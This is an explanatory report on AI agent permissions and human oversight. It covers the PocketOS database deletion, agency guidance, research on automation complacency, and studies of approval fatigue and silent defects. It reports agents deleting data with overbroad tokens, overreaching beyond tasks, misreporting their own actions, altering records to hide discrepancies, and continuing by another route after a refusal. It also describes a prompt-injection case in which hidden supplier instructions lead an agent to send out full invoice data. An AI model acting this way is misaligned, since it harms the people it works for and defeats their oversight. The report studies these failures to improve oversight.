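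The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have chosen a token with narrower access. Crane says that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

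Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens on Railway's list are limited in where they work, while Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do. Custom domains normally belong to the live service, so a token confined to that service's project might still have been able to delete the project's data. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, but the only granular permissions on Railway's list are for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

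This agent could delete the database because a token meant for another purpose also allowed deletion, though nobody had given the agent that authority. The extra permission did no damage while people used the token only for domain commands. It became dangerous once a program that could read files and improvise was working on the same machine.

Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it instructions, also reflected habits formed on scripts. It treated the agent's request like one from a deployment script and deleted the volume immediately, whereas people who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. The API's design suited programs whose authors had decided in advance what to delete, but Abdelwahab writes that agents now strain the assumptions behind it.

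The case is weaker evidence about how managers picture agents, because Crane knew that Cursor was an agent and had given it explicit safety rules. The mistaken belief was about the token. A better understanding of agents might have led PocketOS to search its machines for stray keys, but an ordinary security review might have done the same.

Railway later recovered the data. *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that deletions through the API would also become reversible for 48 hours. This change protects customers from both faulty scripts and agents, so it works regardless of which one people think is sending the request.

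### Which assumptions official guidance drops

In February 2026, NIST invited comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) asks how to set least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". That question hardly arises for a script, because its code lists the actions.

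*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to assume that they may behave unexpectedly. Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the guidance, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on May 1.

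One of its invented scenarios resembles the invoice agent. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a more powerful program to act for them. Scripts can be confused deputies too, but only for actions in their code. In another scenario, an agent installs software patches, and an insider asks it to "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

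The agencies' recommendations abandon several of the assumptions that suit a script:

- Instead of a single review before launch, the guidance recommends a central check on every request, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent acts.
- In place of a lasting login, it recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, and says that extra rights granted for part of a task should end with that part.
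- Several scripts can share a login without much confusion if each always does the same thing. The guidance gives every agent its own identity and keys, and blocks any agent missing from a central register.
- The guidance warns that an agent may act differently even when the instructions look identical.

But the agencies also describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and tell organizations to manage them within their existing security frameworks. They list least privilege and short-lived credentials among the measures to put in place before using any agent, and both would make scripts more secure too. On this view, the same department can manage agents under the same rules as other software, as long as nobody expects agents to behave like scripts.

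The guidance is hard to follow in practice. A check on every request can confirm that the agent is allowed to amend orders, but it can't easily distinguish an honest correction from one made to force a match. Official worked examples aren't available yet either. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting access tokens. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the February paper and a planned demonstration project. NCCoE, the NIST center running the project, lists it as still soliciting comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

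### Is this just poor access management?

Agents may get broad access through ordinary carelessness that has little to do with how people think of them. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway customer, sungkhum, asked what the company would change after the PocketOS deletion. One reply said that anyone who didn't leave a production key in a random file "should be fine". NIST similarly describes shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad access as decades-old problems in identity management. If companies enforced least privilege, the invoice agent would have no right to amend orders, whatever its manager thought it was. The GitHub workflows that Parkinson and colleagues cite also have too much access, even though they really are scripted.

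The Aembit survey strengthens this objection. Most respondents believed that agents get too much access, and 81% agreed that a manipulated prompt could make an agent reveal credentials. These respondents don't see agents as predictable scripts, yet their organizations still use shared accounts. Effort is a plausible reason, since using an existing service account takes much less work than setting up authentication for an agent. 23% of respondents said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes one to three days, 20% said four to ten, and 7% said more than ten.

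But the people who see the danger may not be the ones who issue the logins. Security teams had primary responsibility for agents' access in 28% of the organizations, development or engineering teams in 21%, and specialist identity teams in only 9%. The survey can't show what the people who set up the accounts thought an agent would do.

The objection also overlooks that, under least privilege, somebody has to decide what the task needs. For a script, an administrator can read the code, or record which permissions it uses for a month and remove the rest. Using a month's record for an agent can leave it with too few permissions or too many. The record might omit a permission needed for a rare kind of invoice. And if the agent had been amending orders to make the totals agree, the record would show regular use of the permission to amend orders, and the administrator would keep it.

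Thinking of an agent as a script could do harm even in a careful company. An administrator who did so would take the record of its permissions as a list of what the job requires. Knowing that the agent chooses its own steps would give the administrator a reason to ask what each permission was for and what harm the agent could do with it at worst.

Some agents need dangerous permissions to do their jobs. An invoice agent that pays suppliers, for example, must be able to post payments. The company can limit the amount, restrict payments to known suppliers or require a person's approval above a threshold, but within those limits the risk still builds up from task to task.

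Restricting the agent's own account is also not enough. NIST warns that even a tightly limited agent may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any longer, and use them to gain more access. There may be many such credentials. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026) commissioned by the identity company Token Security, 82% of organizations had agents running that they had not known about, and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security has the same commercial interest as Aembit, so the exact figures deserve the same caution.

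On present evidence, convenience explains more of the excess access than mistaken beliefs about agents do. It accounts for the broad permissions given to both scripts and agents, for PocketOS's token, and for companies using arrangements that their own security staff disapprove of. If narrow, expiring logins were the easiest to create, much of the excess would probably disappear without anyone changing their mind about agents. Somebody would still have to decide whether the invoice agent should be able to amend an order, and that decision depends on what they expect the agent to do.

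## Why people stop checking reliable machines

The permission that lets an invoice agent post a correct payment also lets it post a wrong one, so somebody has to check its work. People tend to check a machine less when it rarely seems to fail, whether they call it automation or an agent. Psychologists studied this tendency in cockpits and control rooms decades before offices had AI agents.

Researchers use two overlapping terms for how people stop checking reliable machines. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means that people rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence themselves.

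*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Suppose the invoice agent accepts the bill for 100 chairs although only 95 arrived. If it raises no flag, so the clerk never opens the warehouse receipt, the clerk makes an error of omission. If it recommends full payment and the clerk approves with the receipt open on the screen, the clerk makes an error of commission.

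### Experiments in simulated cockpits

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those. Its detection rate stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

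After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently with either routine. They could evidently see the failures, but missed more of them when they had other work and the routine's reliability stayed constant.

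This is not necessarily reassuring about agents, even though their results vary from one run to the next. In the simulator, anyone who looked at the right part of the screen could see what the routine had missed, but a reviewer who never learns which of an agent's payments were wrong will experience its reliability as constant.

People may become complacent without being lazy or deciding to check less. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of a human operator, built from simple linked units. The simulation reproduces known results on the decline in monitoring, the effect of variable reliability and the effect of periodically handing control back to the person. This doesn't prove that people think the same way, but it shows that a fairly simple process could produce the pattern.

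The 1993 experiment compared different kinds of automation, so it could not show how people would have done without any. Skitka tested people with and without an automated aid. In that experiment, 80 students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each, following a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Over the eight flights, 100 events required them to press a button, for example when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

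| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid raised students' overall scores but made them much worse at noticing events it did not announce. Students without the aid noticed 97% of these six events, and students with it noticed 59%. (The report's discussion gives 65%, which does not match its own average.) Students also followed the aid's wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, and 23% of them followed all six, although the correct readings were on the same screen. A manager who looked only at total scores would keep the aid. That might be the right decision, unless one of the missed events was as serious as an engine fire.

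After the flights, the students estimated, on average, that the aid had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They underestimated its reliability and still did not check it enough, so overconfidence in the aid can't explain the average student's neglect.

Beliefs may still have made some difference. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors of both types (correlations of −0.35 for omission and −0.44 for commission). But the students who checked most would also have seen the most mistakes, so their checking may have caused their belief. Errors correlated more strongly with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map (0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission). People can apparently leave a job to a machine without thinking the machine is especially good at it.

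Airliners carry two pilots, and many companies require a second signature on large payments. Skitka tested whether a second person helps by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Both students in a pair were responsible for watching the gauges and map. One also handled the joystick and buttons. The other was given 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

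On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. If the members of a pair had each missed events at that rate independently, both would have missed the same event about a tenth of the time, or about 0.6 of the six events. A drop that large should have been easy to detect with 48 crews of each size, but pairs and individuals did not differ significantly. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports that pairs and individuals were also equally prone to errors of commission. Training about the two types of error reduced only commission errors.

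One possible reason is that people make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. A related NASA study found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

### Attention and an impossible task

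Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people are badly suited to watching automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who must also notice when the automation goes wrong. Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a later commentary, draws on psychology and neuroscience to argue that perfect vigilance is impossible.

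An alarm can replace a human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants try to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Companies install a computer because it does a job better than a person, and then ask a person to judge whether it is doing the job properly. The person can't repeat every decision in time, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this kind of checking "an impossible task". It also becomes harder over time, because people lose skills they don't use. A clerk who stops matching invoices by hand may forget which suppliers tend to bill for goods they have not delivered.

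Thorough checking can make performance worse. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

Automation can also hide a developing fault. For example, a controller that compensates for a leak keeps the readings near normal until the leak is too large to control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. An invoice agent violates this principle when it amends an order to make the totals agree, because the change removes the discrepancy a clerk would have looked for.

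In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. When people have several tasks, they pay less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling and more to those they must do themselves. If the machine then misses something or gives bad advice, they have not taken in the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

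Their account fits the 1993 result that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do, but it fits Skitka's first experiment less well. If students with the aid had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than those without it. Their tracking was not significantly better, and they rated the work as equally difficult. The aid's messages may have taken up the attention it freed, or the students may have made less effort without realizing it.

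### When a check is worth its cost

Some neglect is sensible, because checking takes time that people could spend on other work. A check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the failure rate a person believes the machine has, *d* is the chance that a check catches a failure, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the cost of one check.

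Suppose an agent makes large payments to suppliers, and each wrong payment costs the company $50,000. A clerk's check takes five minutes, costs $5, and catches 80% of errors.

| Believed failure rate | Expected saving from one check | Best decision if a check costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $4 | Don't check |
| 1 in 8,000 | $5 | Either |
| 1 in 500 | $80 | Check |

A manager who thinks of the agent as a well-tested script might assume the lowest of these rates. If the true rate is 1 in 500, skipping the checks costs the company an average of $75 per payment, or $375,000 over 5,000 payments. The manager weighed costs and benefits sensibly but started from a false belief about the agent. Colleagues who share that belief will see the decision as efficient.

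Experience may not correct the belief. Suppose the agent gets one payment in 500 wrong, but people discover only one error in 20, perhaps because an underpaid supplier complains. The rest are silent defects, errors that produce no alarm, failed test or other visible sign. The manager will see one error in every 10,000 payments, the same rate that made checking seem wasteful.

Random checks can reveal the true error rate. Checking 1,500 randomly chosen payments would cost $7,500 and have about a 91% chance of catching at least one error if the true rate is 1 in 500. Even a little doubt about the rate can justify checking. If the manager thinks there is a 2% chance that the true rate is 1 in 500 and a 98% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected saving per check is $5.52, slightly more than the $5 each check costs. In this example, a manager who puts the agent in the wrong category will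 neglect checking only if almost certain of that category.

Thinking of an agent as a script can also distort a manager's estimates of the other quantities. If the agent reports its failures as successes, a manager who relies on a glance at the exceptions list will overestimate *d*, and will need a better kind of check rather than more glances. The manager may also underestimate *L* by counting only the damage that a script could do.

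### When low checking is not complacency

If some neglect is sensible, a missed fault is not enough to show complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that low checking counts as complacency only if it falls below the best achievable level, so researchers have to work out that level first. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds, and an operator's other duties make it best to look every twenty seconds. The operator will miss about half the faults while doing the job correctly. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that such behavior "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

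The 1993 experiment is open to this objection because it measured how many failures people caught under different conditions, but not how many they should have caught given their other work. Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply that standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, which assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a simulation of this kind.

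Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than people in other conditions, as one would expect if they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The researchers also found that the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the formula above, a lower failure rate always makes a check less worthwhile. An analyst's choice of model therefore partly determines what counts as too little checking.

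Skitka's first experiment does more to meet the objection. Students without the aid noticed nearly all the unannounced events and tracked the target about as well as the others, so watching the gauges did not have to make tracking worse. The errors of commission are especially hard to excuse, because students could see from the aid's message which reading to check and knew that the reading would be right. However, the students were fulfilling a course requirement, and a missed gauge in a simulation harms nobody. If *L* is close to zero, even a quick glance may not be worth the effort. The experiment shows that people could easily have checked more, but not that they would neglect checks that protect lives or money.

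Alberdi (2009) argues that what looks like complacency may often result from complex decisions under uncertainty, which depend on the case, the operator's skills and the computer's design. In a 2012 conference paper described by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones suggests dropping the word "complacency" and asking separately how large a person who took a risk thought it was and how much risk they were willing to accept.

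British rail investigators considered this approach when they studied near misses among track workers. In one case near Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back along the line after lunch without arranging for trains to stop. They had made a similar walk earlier without incident and assumed it would be safe again. In the formula's terms, the uneventful walk had lowered their estimate of *p*.

After an agent makes a bad payment, an investigator could use the same distinction to tell whether the manager did not foresee the error, or foresaw it and skipped the check to meet a deadline.

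### From gauges to agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review this research in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and argue that it applies to people who oversee agents. The more an agent does, the less its overseers practice the work and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when they need to intervene. Their position paper calls the evidence specific to agents "emerging". *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also extends the idea of automation bias to AI, citing harms that range from false legal accusations to death.

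The findings about divided attention probably apply best to AI agents. A clerk who oversees an agent usually has other work, much like the people in the simulators who had to fly and monitor at once. Unlike that other work, the agent keeps going when the clerk ignores it.

Giving the clerk nothing else to do may help less than it did in the simulator, because an error in a budget is harder to see than a pointer in a red zone. People who only monitored the simulated systems caught failures very efficiently, but the managers whom Wiles and colleagues asked to find errors in documents missed more than half of them.

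The students in Skitka's experiments also had gauges that were always right. An agent's overseer may have nothing equivalent, and the agent may have changed the records a clerk would consult. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them and sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. They also cite research in which experienced programmers did check an agent's work, but took its plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

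It is less clear how the half-hour limit on vigilance applies. The limit concerns continuous watching for rare events, and an agent that makes one serious mistake a week would be very hard to monitor that way. But payments leave records, so a clerk can review them in batches when rested instead of watching the agent continuously, as long as the company can still reverse any that are wrong.

A single failure rate also describes an agent less well than it describes a cockpit aid. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI performance "jagged" because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A manager who sees an agent interpret a complicated contract correctly may assume that it will also count the chairs on a delivery note correctly. Estimating *p* separately for each type of invoice would be safer, but the manager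 would need enough checked examples of each type.

Agents also change which errors people can make. The aid in Skitka's experiments could only give advice, so its wrong instructions did damage only if a student followed them. An agent that can post payments acts on its own mistakes, so the human error is failing to notice and intervene. Neither training nor a second person reduced such errors of omission in those experiments. If the agent has to ask before it pays, a clerk who approves a wrong payment makes an error of commission, which training did reduce.

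## How people approve and review what agents do

A company can require its invoice agent to ask a clerk for approval before it pays a supplier. This request, called an approval prompt, lets a person allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The company can also set limits before the agent starts, have someone watch it work, or review the results afterward. A clerk who thinks of the agent as a script may expect the wrong thing at each of these points.

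| Point of control | What a clerk used to scripts may expect | What the invoice agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | A ban on one step rules out the result | Reach the same result through steps that the limits allow |
| Approval prompts | A request that looks like yesterday's means the same thing | Ask to amend an order, one day to fix a typo and the next to force a match |
| Live monitoring | Trouble will stop the work or produce an error | Carry on as usual after a wrong choice |
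| Review afterward | An empty exceptions list means the payments are right | Leave records that agree because it changed them |

Above all, the clerk expects failures to be obvious. If they were, the clerk could sensibly supervise the agent by ignoring it until something visibly went wrong.

Most evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69% interrupted or redirected an agent while it worked, 52% checked the result at the end, and about half set limits in advance. Many combined methods, but 40% also let agents run with little monitoring.

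Some products give users little choice in how they oversee an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents. With five of them, users can't easily intervene after sending a request until the agent finishes. Twelve either don't offer usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit.

### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they looked at little of what an agent did "unless it is not working". Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

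In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the last two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

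Participants readily identified the visible failures, as expected, since they could not move on until the checks passed. They found and fixed silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Their confidence was much the same whether the agent's work was correct, silently defective or visibly failing. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

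In one task resembling accounts work, the agent had to write code that combined a customer's charges and refunds into a running total, but its code ignored the refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

Few participants skipped checking altogether. The researchers traced how far they got in the 71 tasks with a silent defect:

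| Step | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |

A company that only recorded whether someone had checked the code would have seen 92% compliance. Most of the failures happened because participants checked the wrong thing, and in five tasks they saw the result that revealed the problem but did not understand it. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with agents made no detectable difference.

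A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The evidence is weak, because the second figure comes from six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

The failures that people miss may also be the more serious ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of agent failure, and the users rated the more severe kinds as harder to notice. The researchers also collected 6,623 descriptions of failures from Reddit posts, and in about 10% of them the agent misreported its own actions. One user, for example, found that an agent had updated only 14 of the 15 files it said it had changed. Because these posts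 include only failures that someone discovered, they probably understate how common silent defects are.

### Approving without looking

An approval prompt shows a person the agent's next step, so it should expose some mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. But many people who face frequent prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

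Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.7% of requests if three in a thousand were dangerous.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed one ordinary prompt during a coding session into a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

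The decline fits approval fatigue, but about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Fatigue that builds up during a session can't explain most of those misses, although testers may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work. They also had less to lose than most users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

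That reviewer became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026. It removes many pointless interruptions, but users no longer see a prompt for the dangerous actions it misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed admitted to some inattention:

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
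|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 48% |
| They skim requests | 34% |
| They approve by default | 21% |
| They have become less careful over time | 34% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges | 77% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 64% |

People probably overstate how carefully they review, so actual review may be worse than reported. Most respondents said they looked harder when an action carried more risk, which is sensible, but a dangerous request may look routine. Deadlines also affect review. One interviewee said that when work was due in three hours, they read none of it and shipped it if it passed a test.

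Another interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits they had tried to set. A script usually stops working on an item when someone refuses a step, because its code contains no alternative. An agent still has its goal after a refusal and may try another way to reach it, so a clerk who won't let it amend an order to make the totals agree may need to forbid it from changing any record for that purpose.

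### Approving what nobody asked for

People also approve actions that go beyond the task when the prompt describes them clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

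One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model reviewed actions first, and it referred all seven cases of overreach to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group that wrote rules in advance blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action and 54% for the group with the AI reviewer. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who decided on every action. That difference remained statistically significant when Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rule-writers and the AI-reviewer group did not.

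The weakness was mostly in the "ask" rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and they then usually approved the action. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked two cases of overreach without blocking any necessary action, yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

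Approval fatigue does not explain this result well, because the rule-writers approved more overreach despite seeing fewer prompts (about 11 each, compared with 18 for people who decided on every action). They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but Yan's data can't show why they were more lenient.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if a user might welcome it. For example, all 31 rule-writers who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. Other approvals are harder to defend. In 24 of 56 cases where participants had said beforehand that the agent should never take an action, they later approved it. Participants' own money and messages were not at risk, so people may be stricter in real life.

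### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Someone who reads every approval prompt may still not see what an action will accomplish. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called "report.csv" and then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives no sign that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

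The same problem could arise with the chair invoice even without an attacker. An agent might ask to correct an order's total and later ask to update a delivery record. A clerk could reasonably approve each request, since orders and delivery records sometimes contain errors. Together, the changes would make the company pay for five chairs it never received.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt helps. They divided 80 volunteers among four designs, and each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

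| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

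The design in the last row, consequence-based approval, shows the reviewer the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, for instance that the agent built the attachment from full invoice data. It also links that description to the recorded events so that the reviewer can check it.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging that information around the consequence seemed to help further, but the evidence for this is weak. The adjusted estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so reviewers had more reason to stay suspicious than a clerk who sees one bad request a month.

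The consequence display also depends on software that tracks which records went into each file. In a separate test, that software detected 107 of 120 violations. When the software could block actions directly, one agent did something unsafe in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, but the agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

### More freedom and more interruptions

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience with them. Blockchain News summarizes figures on Claude Code use that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

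These figures could mean that oversight decays as people grow used to an agent and stop checking its steps. They could also mean that people move to a better form of oversight, letting routine steps run and intervening when something looks wrong. The interruptions fit the second reading, because someone who has turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and has to interrupt it instead.

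More interruptions don't necessarily mean more control, because some may only replace refusals. The Decoder is more skeptical and reads the figures as a large increase in agents' freedom without much more intervention. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default setting. Part of the change may therefore reflect users learning to adjust the product to their liking.

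Neither set of figures measures how many mistakes people caught. *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of their prompts. They objected about as often when they left all the coding to the agent as when they shared the work. Yet code written entirely by agents introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone, so users can object often and still miss serious defects.

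Counting interventions can also miss good oversight. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a silent defect spent nearly 11 minutes on the task, compared with about 6 for those who missed it. Those who fixed it also spent a larger share of their time without typing. Some were probably reading or thinking, which a log of clicks and interruptions would record as inactivity.

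Mitchell and colleagues defend the strongest form of the view that human oversight decays. They argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users lose practice at the work, yet must judge each request as an expert would, often without having followed the agent's plan closely. If developers train new models on people's responses, a tired reviewer's careless approval could also teach the next model that the action was acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues propose pausing at important decisions, rotating reviewers, training people to recognize signs of fatigue, and adopting procedures that keep people skilled at the underlying work.

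The fall in refusals during Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue. Studies of agents give less support to the claim about lasting skill loss. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did. But a single comparison of 36 people can't rule out a slow decline in skill.

There is also some evidence that people oversee agents better when they review plans instead of individual actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Some of those users may only want a different approach, but they are at least thinking about what the agent is going to do. An accounts department might get more from a clerk who judges the agent's plan for handling disputed invoices than from one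 who approves each entry. The clerk would still have to check the results, because agents don't always follow approved plans.

### Habit, visibility or the wrong category

None of these studies asked people what kind of system they thought an agent was and tested whether the answer predicted how they checked its work. Wiles and colleagues varied what people called the agent, but these studies did not. Their results can still show where a wrong idea of what kind of system an agent is probably doesn't explain how people checked it.

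In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 63% also doubted that agents were really taking the actions they claimed. People with such doubts don't picture an agent as a script that either works or raises an error. A fifth of those who answered the permission questions approved requests by default, and some probably did so despite such doubts. In Yan's experiment, the prompts plainly described what the agent would do, so a false picture of its behavior can't account for most of the approvals. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more of the evidence, although nobody had corrected their idea of what an agent is.

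The experiment with silent defects comes closest to testing the idea that an agent is like a script. Participants knew that the automatic checks were limited, but some still treated a pass as proof that the code was right. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had really performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but more of their checks led them to recognize the defect.

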